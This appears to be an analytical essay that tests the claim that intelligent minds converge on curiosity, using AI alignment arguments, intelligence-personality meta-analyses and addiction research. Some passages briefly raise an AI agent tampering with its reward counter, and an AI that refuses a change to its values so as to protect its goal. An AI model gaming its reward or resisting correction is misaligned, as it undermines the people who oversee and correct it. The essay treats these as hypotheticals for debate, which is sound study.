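# Human counterexamples to convergent curiosity: addiction, routine and contemplative cessation

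## The claim that intelligence brings curiosity, and what would count against it

Curiosity is the motivation to gain information, whether or not it is useful, and is felt as wanting to know. People have it in varying amounts. Biologists have described exploratory play in rats and octopuses, and a rudimentary version of curiosity even in fruit flies. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make a stronger claim, called the "convergence claim", that minds of high general intelligence tend to converge on curiosity, however different their other aims are.

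Much of the interest in the claim comes from worry about what would follow if AI displaced humanity. Many people find a successor that explores, and tires of repetition, less dismal than one that makes paper clips for ever. In 2023 Elon Musk proposed a safety plan in which his company xAI would build a "maximally curious" system, arguing that it would find humanity too interesting to lose. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Scott Alexander, 2023) replied that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit. Musk's plan does not depend on the convergence claim, because he meant to train curiosity into the machine, but if the claim is true, intelligence would produce some of that curiosity without the training.

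Some capable people turn away from novelty. Drug dependence can narrow a life to one pursuit. Some patients lose their drive after a brain injury but keep their intellect. Other people settle into fixed habits. Some Buddhist practitioners seek cessation, a term for both the end of craving and a meditative state in which, by their accounts, perception and feeling stop. Whether any of them count against the convergence claim depends on exactly what it asserts.

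### Curiosity and its neighbours

Curiosity aims at an answer. A reader who finishes a dull detective novel to learn who did it is curious. Novelty-seeking is a preference for new stimuli or options over familiar ones, and it can occur without any wish to understand them. Someone who orders a different dish on every visit, and never wonders how the kitchen makes it, seeks novelty. Researchers disagree about how distinct the two are. *A shared novelty-seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* traces both creativity and curiosity to one novelty-seeking mechanism. Even if that is right about people, the distinction matters for the convergence claim, because a mind could seek new sensations forever without learning anything. Boredom is the unpleasant sense that an activity has nothing more to offer, as on the fiftieth run through the same level of a video game.

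Two further ideas come from decision theory and involve no feelings. The explore-exploit trade-off is the choice between trying uncertain options to learn about them and taking the best option already known, as when a diner chooses between a reliable restaurant and a new one. Suppose, as textbooks often do, that a player chooses between levers. One always pays 6, while an untried lever pays either 10 on every pull (probability 0.2) or nothing on every pull (probability 0.8). With N pulls left, staying with the known lever earns 6N. Trying the new lever once, and then keeping whichever is better, earns on average 0.2 × 10N + 0.8 × 6(N − 1), or 6.8N − 4.8, which is more than 6N only when N is greater than 6. To earn the most on average, a player with five pulls left should therefore not explore, and a player with a thousand left should explore exactly once and then pull the same lever until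 the end.

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning some fact first. A weather forecast has it for someone about to leave without an umbrella and lacks it for someone who will stay indoors regardless. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard definition in words, and in symbols it reads:

VOI(X) = E[ max over a of E(U | a, X) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

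X is the fact, a ranges over the available actions, and U measures how good the outcome is. For example, a walker notices an odd patch of soil that has a one in a hundred chance of hiding coins worth 1,000, and digging costs 20. Digging blind loses 10 on average, so the walker should walk on and earn nothing. With a perfect metal detector, the walker digs only when it beeps, which happens one time in a hundred, and then nets 980. The reading is therefore worth 9.8, and even an agent with no feelings about soil would pay up to that much for it. On this model, as Bostrom notes, information never has negative value, and a fact that could not alter any decision has zero value. The model also assumes that nobody values knowledge for its own sake, as a curious person does.

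A mind has a terminal value when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental value when it wants something only because it leads to something else. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses this distinction to separate three senses of "curiosity". The word can mean a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until an explanation turns up; the evolved drive by which natural selection got animals to behave that way; or something people value for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun. Soares grants that an effective AI will probably need the behaviours, but denies that it will therefore have the terminal value. In much of the argument over convergence, people infer the value from the behaviours without noticing that they have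 done so.

### Three strengths of the claim

The universal form of the claim is that every highly intelligent mind values exploration for its own sake. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky report that they often hear something like this. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe people who ask how a thing could be truly intelligent if it stayed in a rut and refused to learn.

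The statistical form of the claim is that most intelligent minds, rather than all, are curious. Careful defenders tend to hold this version, and they usually restrict it to the kinds of mind that engineers or evolution are likely to produce.

In the much weaker instrumental form, all highly intelligent minds explore as far as exploring serves their goals. Hardly anyone disputes this. Even Bostrom, the best-known opponent of the idea that intelligence brings particular final goals, argues that agents with a wide range of goals will want many kinds of information as a means. He also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need its own knowledge, that learning takes time and effort, and that some goals include not knowing certain things. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain.

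All three forms of the claim assume a definition of intelligence that does not include curiosity. If "intelligent" meant "eager to learn new things", the universal claim would be true by definition, and no human case could count against it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and under that definition the claim could be false.

### Why intelligence might bring curiosity

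One argument starts from evolution. A creature can't tell in advance which facts will matter, so if it investigates only when it foresees a benefit, it will miss many useful ones. An appetite for knowledge leads it to learn more of them, which helps it over a lifetime even if many of the facts it learns seem useless. Such an appetite would also explain what the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein called the theoretical puzzle of curiosity, which is that information attracts people strongly even when it brings no outside benefit. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) reprints his remark.

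Engineers have met the same problem. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial, error and reward, the rewards for a hard task may be so rare that the program never finds one. A common remedy is to give it an internal bonus for novelty, surprise or information gained. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues study rewards of this kind in simulation in *Merits of Curiosity*. A commenter on Soares's post applies the point to convergence, arguing that a superintelligence could plan to explore without any drive to do so, but that something has to get it to superintelligence first, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way of doing that. This seems to be the defenders' strongest argument. Their opponents mostly discuss what a mind would want once it is capable, rather than how it becomes capable.

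John David Pressman, who has built agents out of language models, offers the most developed version of the statistical claim. He thinks boredom helps keep a mind running, and that the claim's critics are wrong to treat it as just another taste, like liking fat. When a system generates each step from the steps before it, any repetition becomes part of its input and makes further repetition more likely, until it outputs the same word endlessly. Pressman therefore expects any working agent of this type to include something that breaks the loop, and he interprets boredom as a way of preventing such loops over several timescales. He thinks boredom also pushes an agent to explore more whenever its rate of learning drops too low.

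On that basis he puts the chance that AI successors will get bored at 90%. He also gives a 90% chance that they will keep learning actively, partly because people do and partly because successful agents so far, such as Nvidia's Minecraft-playing system Voyager, have tended to follow some sort of self-adjusting curriculum. He gives an 80% chance that they will avoid wireheading, which means triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal normally tracks. Pressman concedes that a planner that pursues only reward will find it easier to tamper with the reward counter than to do the assigned work. He is hopeful because developers run into the problem early. If cheating stops agents from being useful, anyone who gets a general agent to work must have trained it not to cheat, which he compares to the way most people learn to stay away from heroin.

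Pressman tells readers to take these numbers seriously but not literally. He multiplies them by three others, for consciousness, for the existence of other minds to care about, and for caring about them, and gets about a 46% chance of successors that people would recognise as valuable. He then lowers this to a third to allow for whatever he left out. This multiplication treats the items as independent, but on his own account boredom and active learning are not, since a fall in learning triggers both.

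There is a larger gap between Pressman's mechanism and a love of discovery. A loop-breaker needs only to produce something different, so random variation would satisfy it, as would a game level in slightly altered colours. The response to falling learning rates is closer to curiosity because it tracks whether the system is finding anything out, but it could still regulate the system's behaviour without the system valuing knowledge. Pressman's argument makes exploratory behaviour likely, and perhaps a drive to explore, but it gives less support for curiosity as a terminal value. He does not claim certainty about goals. He grants that AI models may come to represent the world in similar ways and still pursue different things, and that someone could give powerful hardware a dumb goal.

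Admirers of the philosopher Nick Land argue that instrumental curiosity would become terminal curiosity over time. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that weird minds are possible. It disputes only that a mind which reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay bound to some thin goal left over from training. In the Landian view, under open-ended selection the drive for more intelligence and better models of the world becomes an end in itself. But selection acts on what agents do, so an agent that investigates for instrumental reasons survives as well as one that investigates for its own sake, provided that it investigates equally well. The Landian needs a further reason to think that terminal curiosity would prevail.

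### How a mind could explore without it

Yudkowsky made the case against convergence in 2009, with boredom as his example. He warned against the thought that any rational agent faces the explore-exploit trade-off and must therefore get bored with exploiting now and then. Getting bored is one way of exploring. Evolution gave it to people as a means, and people now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. An agent devoted to making paper clips would handle the trade-off differently. Early on it would put large resources into searching for better methods. As the search yielded less and less, it would shift those resources to production, and it would use the best method it had found over and over, with nothing in it that objected to the repetition. Yudkowsky also imagined aliens who spend eternity on the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered and leave the search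 for a better one to mindless machines. (The economist Robin Hanson doubted that even human beings want as much novelty as Yudkowsky supposed.)

Sixteen years later, Yudkowsky and Soares extended the argument to curiosity. They argue that a mind need not delight in discovery to investigate things, because it can calculate the value of information instead. The natural objection is that the value of some discoveries can't be calculated in advance, as when an odd patch of soil gives no sign of the treasure beneath it and only idle curiosity would make anyone dig. They answer that people have hunches about what deserves a look because looking benefited their ancestors. Another sort of mind could study past lucky finds, form the general concept of information that turns out to be useful for unforeseen reasons, and set a policy for when to investigate. It would investigate strange squawking in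 the bathroom every time and discoloured ground only when looking takes little effort, and it would revise the policy as results came in.

A mind without humanlike curiosity might investigate the world better than people do. Human curiosity developed long before science, and it doesn't reliably favor useful explanations. People were satisfied with the idea that Thor's anger caused lightning, while students often find the mathematics of the true explanation tedious, although it is far more useful. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that started out curious might replace the drive with something more efficient.

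A mind without curiosity may have no reason to acquire it, even if curiosity is enjoyable. In one thought experiment, an AI wants nothing except titanium cubes. It can foresee that if it were altered to seek happiness, it would be happy and would refuse to change back. But it declines because it can also foresee that there would be fewer cubes. It would decline curiosity for the same reason. Similarly, a driver opens car doors to get into cars and has no use for a drug that makes opening them thrilling. Someone addicted to that drug might never get to the shops.

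They also imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake but cannot work out the ideal recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind once, then turn all the remaining galaxies into copies of the best one. This is the thousand-pull lever problem on a much larger scale. It also shows how weak the instrumental form of the convergence claim is, since the superintelligence fully satisfies it and then stops exploring for good.

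The argument shows that calculation could substitute for curiosity, but Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain that real systems will work this way. They call pure calculation the most likely outcome, but allow that language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They are more confident only that AIs will not care about specifically human curiosity. Their picture also assumes a mind that can already estimate the value of an unforeseen discovery. An agent early in its training cannot do that, so their argument does not refute the developmental argument for a curiosity drive.

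### What one human case can do

One highly intelligent person who places no terminal value on exploration is enough to refute the universal claim that intelligence brings curiosity. A defender can still dispute whether a given person fits that description, by arguing that the person is not intelligent enough for the tendency to show, or that the person still loves discovery but illness or compulsion blocks it. Assessing any real case mostly means examining these two replies.

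Human counterexamples barely affect the statistical claim. Suppose someone drew a capable mind at random and found it incurious. That result has a probability of 10% if nine in ten capable minds are curious and 50% if only half are, so it would favour the lower figure by five to one. But authors search for human counterexamples rather than drawing at random, and in a population of billions they would find one under either figure, so finding one leaves the odds about where they were. Testing the statistical claim requires rates and correlations. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives a similar warning, distinguishing the possibility that intelligence and motives need not go together from the much stronger claim that there is almost no relationship between them. A human counterexample supports only the first of these.

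Human cases are also limited evidence about minds in general. Bostrom describes human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so even a large human sample is in a sense one data point. This limits what both curious and incurious people can show. Incurious people may be slightly better evidence, because evolution gave the human brain an innate curiosity drive. If intelligence can persist in that brain after the drive has subsided, intelligence as such does not seem to need it moment by moment. But nearly all of these people were curious as children, so their cases bear on whether a mind needs curiosity to stay intelligent, but not on whether it needs curiosity to become intelligent.

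A human case may not count against the instrumental claim. Someone who has tried twenty careers, found one that suits them, and never looks at another is exploiting what they have learned, which is the right choice by the lever calculation. A counterexample would need a person to pass up information that they themselves expect to serve their goals well enough to be worth getting. People do this all the time, out of fear, fatigue or craving, but a defender will say that it shows a lapse in rationality and not a different way of being intelligent.

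### Four tests

These difficulties suggest what to ask of any person or group put forward as a counterexample.

1. The mind stays capable. Reasoning, memory and planning should hold up, on formal tests or in demanding work. If intellect and exploration decline together, the case fits the convergence claim and even lends it a little support.

2. Exploration falls overall instead of moving to another object. A traveller who gives up travelling for number theory has redirected their curiosity. Redirection is easy to miss because, as Yudkowsky observed in 2009, human boredom works mainly at a middle level: nobody minds repeating breaths, and few people tire of thinking as such. A person may eat the same breakfast for forty years so as to have the morning free for research. The evidence has to cover more of a life than the part that looks monotonous.

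3. The state lasts. Everyone rests, and a lull after a long search is ordinary exploitation. Duration matters for a second reason, which the lever example brings out: the more pulls remain, the more an untried option is worth. A person of thirty who stops exploring for good is harder to explain as a sensible exploiter than a person of ninety who does the same.

4. The person endorses it on reflection, meaning that they approve of their desire or way of life after informed and unhurried thought. Behaviour cannot settle this. A depressed scientist may stop inquiring and still prize inquiry above everything, in which case the universal claim survives. Nor does persistence amount to approval, since the brain produces wanting (the pull towards a reward) and liking (the pleasure taken in it) by partly separate systems, and people can go on wanting what they neither enjoy nor respect. Approval given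 afterwards has a weakness of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person who swallowed a pill for titanium cubes would plead to keep the obsession, and that this is no reason to take the pill. More weight belongs to people who chose the change beforehand, knowing what they would give up, and to those who have lived on both sides of it.

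## How closely intelligence and curiosity go together in people

If most intelligent minds are curious, people who do well on intelligence tests should tend to be more curious than people who do badly. Psychologists have collected data on this for about a century, and they usually report it as a correlation between −1 and 1. At 0, knowing one trait doesn't help to predict the other, and at 1, it predicts the other exactly. For intelligence and curiosity, most of the large pooled estimates fall between 0.15 and 0.4. More intelligent people do tend to be more curious, but a correlation of this size still allows for a great many intelligent people who are not especially curious.

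### What the questionnaires measure

Intelligence tests set problems that have right answers. Curiosity scales mostly ask people how well various statements describe them.

Researchers most often study openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Its narrower components, called facets, include curiosity and interest in ideas, but also daydreaming, love of art and willingness to question convention. Someone could score high on openness through daydreaming and a love of art without being very curious, so facet scores are better evidence about curiosity than the total score.

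A second measure is need for cognition. *Need for cognition, academic self-efficacy and parental education* quotes the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, who defined it as a "tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful cognitive activity". This differs slightly from wanting to know things, since a person who solves chess problems all day might score high and never wonder about anything besides chess. Epistemic curiosity scales are closer to measuring curiosity because they cover the pleasure of learning something new and the discomfort of an unsolved problem.

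Sensation-seeking, an appetite for intense or thrilling experience, is closer to novelty-seeking than to curiosity.

### The correlations

The largest study of these relationships is *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools results from earlier studies and gives the bigger ones more weight. It includes 60,690 correlations between personality and ability from 1,325 studies, covering about two million people in more than 50 countries. Stanek and Ones also reported the results that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The studies in their public archive, the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, date from 1925 to 2013, and two-thirds of the correlations come from the United States. Most of the correlations come from unpublished sources, so journals' preference for striking results is less likely to have inflated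 the averages.

Stanek and Ones sorted every questionnaire and test into a common scheme of 79 personality traits and 97 abilities, averaged the correlations for each pair, and corrected the averages for measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not due to measurement error. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.31 becomes 0.40.

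An appendix to the book, *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, lists the corrected correlations with general mental ability, meaning whatever performance on many different tests has in common.

| Trait | Correlation | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 83 | 27,990 |
| Need for cognition | 0.28 | 29 | 9,476 |
| Openness overall | 0.26 | 368 | 280,446 |
| Curiosity | 0.17 | 12 | 9,400 |
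| Sensation-seeking | 0.06 | 79 | 24,581 |
| Variety-seeking | 0.04 | 44 | 26,897 |
| Routine-seeking | −0.13 | 30 | 11,759 |

Intelligent people tend to like ideas, but they are barely fonder of novelty than other people. This is a reason to distinguish curiosity from novelty-seeking, even if they share a mechanism in the brain. It is compatible with John David Pressman's argument that boredom keeps agents out of loops, which requires every working mind to have some boredom but doesn't require smarter minds to have more.

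The figure for curiosity is the most relevant and among the least certain. It comes from only 12 samples, and Stanek and Ones estimate that in most new studies the true correlation would fall between 0.01 and 0.33. Industriousness and compassion correlate more strongly with general mental ability, at 0.32 and 0.26, so anyone who takes the table as evidence that intelligence draws minds towards curiosity should probably conclude the same about those two traits. However, most of the people behind those two numbers seem to come from a single large American study, Project Talent, and *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, another of the book's appendices, notes that some results weaken without it.

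Other meta-analyses have found similar correlations. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, pooled 272 studies of 162,636 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between openness and intelligence. They included only four widely used families of questionnaire, because they thought an earlier analysis by Stanek had combined scales that might differ in important ways. Facets related to intellectual engagement again correlated more strongly with intelligence than the other facets of openness did. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, found a correlation of 0.23 between general intelligence and scores on need for cognition and a closely related scale.

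### How many intelligent people are below average in curiosity

Stanek and Ones adopt benchmarks under which a correlation of 0.2 is medium and one of 0.3 is large. Those labels suit a field in which most effects are small, but working out how many exceptions a given correlation allows is more useful for assessing the convergence claim.

Suppose that intelligence and curiosity are both normally distributed (more exactly, jointly normal), that each is measured in standard deviations from its average, and that the correlation between them is r. Among people whose intelligence is z, curiosity is then also normally distributed, with an average of rz and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The share of those people who are below the general average in curiosity is:

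P(curiosity < 0 | intelligence = z) = Φ( −rz / √(1 − r²) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. People two standard deviations above average in intelligence have an IQ of 130 on the usual scale.

- If r = 0.3, their average curiosity is 0.6 and its standard deviation is √0.91, or about 0.954. The general average is 0.6 / 0.954 = 0.629 standard deviations below theirs, and Φ(−0.629) is about 0.26.
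- If r = 0.2, the same steps give 0.4 / 0.980 = 0.408, and Φ(−0.408) is about 0.34.

So between a quarter and a third of people with an IQ of 130 would be less curious than the average person. The share is 19% using the correlation of 0.40 for interest in ideas, and 37% using the correlation of 0.17 for curiosity. It would be 50% if the traits were unrelated, and would fall below 1% only if the correlation exceeded about 0.76, which is far higher than any in the table. Similarly, with a correlation of −0.13 between intelligence and liking routine, about 40% of people with an IQ of 130 would like routine more than the average person does.

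Comparing gifted people with everyone else gives a rough check on the calculation. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a meta-analysis in which gifted people scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on openness. If their scores are about as spread out as other people's, roughly 32% of them score below the general average, which is close to the calculated result for a correlation of 0.2.

Below-average curiosity is far from no curiosity, though, and the correlation matters more at the extremes. About 2.3% of the population is at least two standard deviations below average in curiosity. At an IQ of 130 and a correlation of 0.3, the same formula with −2 in place of 0 gives about 0.3%, which makes very low curiosity seven times rarer. This is probably the best support for the statistical claim in the human data. About one person in 300 at that IQ would still score this low, but refuting the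 universal claim would require a closer look at individuals, because a person with a low score may still value discovery for its own sake.

### Whether curiosity builds intelligence

The convergence claim is that intelligence makes people curious. But a correlation between the two could also arise because curiosity makes people intelligent, or because something else, such as a bookish home, encourages both.

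The second possibility comes from investment theory, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in 1963. He distinguished fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill that people acquire. In his theory, people invest their fluid intelligence in learning, and their interests and effort help determine how much crystallized intelligence they gain. A curious child reads more and ends up knowing more than an equally able child who isn't curious.

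The influence could also run the other way, from ability to curiosity. One argument, as Anglim and colleagues summarise it, is that people like what they are good at. *Becoming a “Hungry Mind”* describes a version called the environmental success hypothesis, in which able children succeed at mental tasks more often, enjoy them more, gain confidence and so seek harder ones. The influence could also run both ways. Ziegler, Schroeter and colleagues (2018), in *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest*, develop a model in which openness and ability influence each other over many years, through what people notice, feel and do in particular situations.

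If curiosity works mainly by helping people accumulate knowledge, it should correlate more strongly with crystallized than with fluid intelligence. Schweitzer and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 with crystallized and 0.18 with fluid intelligence, and Anglim and colleagues found the same pattern for openness. But causation could also run the other way, since people who already know a lot may find more things interesting.

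School results are also consistent with investment. In *The hungry mind*, von Stumm, Hell and Chamorro-Premuzic (2011) combined meta-analytic correlations in statistical models and argued that intellectual curiosity is a "third pillar" of academic performance, alongside intelligence and effort. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Intellectual Curiosity Predicts Academic Success, Study Finds*, the analysis drew on 200 studies in which students rated their own curiosity. Curiosity predicted performance about as well as conscientiousness did, and less well than intelligence. If curiosity came automatically with intelligence, a measure of curiosity would add little to a prediction already based on an intelligence test.

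More direct tests of learning have given the idea less support. In the four laboratory studies in *Better open than intellectual*, which had a total of 649 participants, people who were more open to experience gained more knowledge, largely regardless of their cognitive ability. Intellectual curiosity had no such relationship with learning. Anglim and colleagues point to another difficulty, which is that conscientious people work harder but are no more intelligent on average.

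Studies that follow the same people over time can better separate the effect of intelligence on curiosity from the effect of curiosity on intelligence. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 and again a year later. Pupils who began with a higher need for cognition gained more in fluid intelligence, and those who began with higher fluid intelligence gained more in need for cognition. Neither predicted gains in crystallized intelligence, where investment theory would predict the clearest effect. The study was small and covered only one year of adolescence, and curiosity keeps changing with age, but the results suggest that both effects are real.

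This result gives the convergence claim mixed support. Insofar as curiosity builds ability, the correlation fits the developmental argument for a curiosity drive, but it gives no reason to expect curiosity in a mind that is already capable. Any effect of ability on curiosity would run in the direction the claim requires, but the proposed mechanism depends on children enjoying success and adults rewarding them for it.

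### Self-ratings, selected samples and unfamiliar minds

As SciTechDaily noted in an article on Stanek and Ones's work, personality research still often relies on asking people whether they agree with written statements, as it did a century ago. This could bias the correlation upwards, because some scales that count towards openness include items on how clever the respondent is. The correlation is then partly between tested and self-rated intelligence, although Anglim and colleagues cite a correlation of only about 0.33 between those two. Self-reports could also bias the correlation downwards, because people may judge themselves against those around them. A physicist surrounded by other physicists may consider herself only moderately curious, when almost anyone else would call her obsessive.

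Selection is more likely to make the correlation too low. Of Stanek and Ones's correlations, 30% came from students and another 23% from job applicants, employees and soldiers. Universities and employers choose people partly for ability, which narrows the range of intelligence in the sample and tends to lower its correlation with anything else. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* explains that researchers can correct for this statistically, but Stanek and Ones did not do so. The correlation in the whole population may therefore be somewhat higher than their tables show, and the share of incurious intelligent people somewhat lower.

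Better measurement would not help much with minds outside the human range, because the human trend may not extend to them. A defender of convergence could apply the formula above to a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance of below-average curiosity would be less than one in a thousand, and with any positive correlation, a sufficiently intelligent mind would almost certainly be above average in curiosity. This calculation assumes that the trend continues in a straight line far beyond the people who produced it. On the same assumption, a child who grows six centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten would be more than three metres tall at forty. The trend also comes entirely from people, who are a narrow sample of possible minds. If it exists because people come to enjoy what they do well, there is no reason to expect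 it in a mind that takes no enjoyment in success.

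## Drug dependence

A person with drug dependence keeps taking a drug, finds it hard to stop, and often continues despite serious harm. Doctors also use the term more narrowly, to mean that the body has adapted to a drug and reacts badly when the drug is withdrawn. A cancer patient on morphine may be dependent in this narrow sense without craving the drug, and a former smoker may crave cigarettes years after the physical adaptation has gone. One of the American psychiatric manual's eleven criteria for "substance use disorder" is giving up important social, work or leisure activities because of the drug.

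That criterion makes dependence look like a counterexample to the convergence claim. Someone who used to read, travel and argue about politics may now spend most of the day finding money and a dealer, taking the drug and recovering from it. To refute the claim, though, such a person would have to stay capable, lose interest in exploring generally, remain that way, and approve of it on reflection. Many dependent people meet one or two of these conditions, but it is hard to find anyone who clearly meets all four.

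### How a drug narrows a life

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers explained dependence by tolerance and withdrawal. With repeated use of heroin or alcohol, the same dose has less effect (tolerance), and stopping brings on sickness, shaking or distress (withdrawal). Opponent-process theory explains both with one mechanism. A drug sets off a pleasant process in the brain, and the brain responds with an unpleasant process that counteracts it. With repetition, the pleasant process stays the same size, while the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer. The user therefore enjoys the drug less, feels worse when it wears off, and eventually takes it mainly for relief.

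Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, accept that many people take drugs for relief but doubt that this is the main problem. Cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, yet people become addicted to it. Many others complete detoxification and relapse months after their withdrawal has ended. Robinson and Berridge's own theory, first published in 1993, depends on the difference between wanting a reward and liking it.

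Wanting something and enjoying it usually go together, so people seldom notice the difference, but experimenters can separate them. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of the brain that deal with reward. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips just as healthy rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they enjoyed it more. Lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure, but people with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, can report their pleasure directly, and they give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting one.

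According to the theory, addiction develops in four steps:

1. Repeated doses, especially in binges with gaps between them, make the dopamine system of a vulnerable person react more and more strongly to the drug. This is sensitisation, the opposite of tolerance.
2. The stronger reaction becomes attached to whatever accompanies the drug, such as a pipe, a street corner or a vivid mental image.
3. Dopamine produces wanting and not liking, so these cues set off stronger urges even though the drug is no more enjoyable than before, and perhaps less.
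4. Sensitisation lasts for months or years after the last dose, so someone who is long past withdrawal, and expects little pleasure, can still relapse.

The urges come in bursts. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving on a long flight until it nears its end. People can also act on an urge without being aware of it. Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

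Wanting and liking are not always so clearly separate. *The effects of nicotine dependence and acute abstinence* compared 20 dependent smokers with 20 occasional ones, who chose between cigarettes, chocolate and music and then pressed a button repeatedly to earn their choice. The dependent smokers reported both wanting and liking cigarettes more than the occasional smokers did. They chose chocolate less often, but worked just as hard for it when they did. This suggests that chocolate still appealed to them, but less than cigarettes did.

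In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman gives a different account of how drugs displace other interests. He argues that drug use follows the ordinary rules of choice. People tend to choose whichever option seems better today and seldom compare whole ways of living. A drug can seem the better option every day even though using it makes all the options worse, including the drug itself.

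A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Let f be the share of recent days on which a person used the drug. Suppose that a day with the drug is worth 8 − 6f and a day without it is worth 6 − 6f. Whatever f is, the drug is better by 2, so a person who decides one day at a time will use it every day. But the average value of that person's days is:

f(8 − 6f) + (1 − f)(6 − 6f) = 6 − 4f

This falls from 6 for someone who never uses the drug to 2 for someone who uses it daily. A single day off does nothing for the daily user, who has lost friends, work and hobbies that one sober day will not bring back. Only a long run of sober days would bring them back, and each of those days seems like a mistake at the time.

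Heyman relies heavily on national surveys in which most people who had ever been dependent had stopped, usually without treatment. Robinson and Berridge accept much of this. By their figures, only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. They think many of these people never became strongly sensitised. Their theory is meant to explain the rest, who feel intense urges to take a drug even when they sincerely want to quit.

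On either account, a dependent person could still value discovery for its own sake. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, craving overpowers the person's other motives. In Heyman's, the person chooses the drug each day over the pleasure of finding things out, partly because the drug has already reduced that pleasure.

Dependent people may also explore a great deal to get the drug. Robinson and Berridge use this to argue that addiction is more than a habit, since raising money, finding a supplier and negotiating a purchase present new problems every day that take ingenuity to solve. This resembles the kind of mind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which investigates whatever its goal requires and has no further interest in the answers. It also fits the instrumental form of the convergence claim.

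### Experiments on exploration

Since about 2012, psychologists have tested drug-dependent people on "bandit" tasks, which are computer versions of the lever problem in which every payoff is unknown at first. Exploration in these tasks can be random, when the player chooses less consistently, or directed, when the player picks an option to learn about it, which is closer to curiosity.

In *Smoking and the bandit*, Addicott, Pearson and colleagues (2012) gave 18 smokers and 17 non-smokers a task with six options. The smokers switched between options less often over the first 300 choices. The study was small, and a count of switches cannot distinguish directed exploration from random choice.

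Morris, Baek and colleagues (2015), in *Biases in the Explore–Exploit Tradeoff in Addictions*, measured directed exploration in 32 people with alcohol use disorder who had been sober for about 17 weeks on average. Participants watched a clock hand make a five-second turn and pressed a key to stop it, believing that their timing determined how much money they won or lost. The expected payoff was actually the same wherever they stopped the hand, so the task measured willingness to face uncertainty more than skill at finding a better option. Morris and colleagues counted a choice as exploratory when the player stopped the hand in whichever part of the turn they had learned less about. The participants with alcohol use disorder explored less than healthy volunteers, both when playing to win money and when playing to avoid losing it, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled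 for smoking.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Imprecise action selection in substance use disorder* (2020) tested 147 people seeking treatment for problems with alcohol, cannabis, stimulants, opioids and other drugs, along with 54 healthy people. Each played 20 short games with three options. The patients sought information about as much as the healthy group did, but they had trouble settling on a good option after finding one. They also learned more slowly from losses and faster from wins. They scored worse overall, by a third of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 37% of the patients did better than the average healthy person.

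These studies conflict on whether dependent people explore too little or settle too little. They covered different drugs, tasks and lengths of abstinence. Results are inconsistent even among smokers. The 13 smokers among Morris and colleagues' healthy volunteers explored more than non-smokers when they could win money and less when they could lose it. *Effort and substance use*, which tested effort rather than exploration, found more random choices in former smokers and in people with both tobacco and opioid problems, but not in current smokers. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that dependent people stop exploring.

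In drug dependence, the subject of exploration may matter more than the amount. *Electrophysiological Markers of Aberrant Cue-Specific Exploration in Hazardous Drinkers* describes a task that occasionally introduced new pictures, some related to alcohol. Hazardous drinkers tried the new alcohol pictures more often than other people did and the new non-alcohol pictures less often. A task with only neutral pictures would have made these drinkers look less exploratory, when at least part of their exploration had shifted to alcohol.

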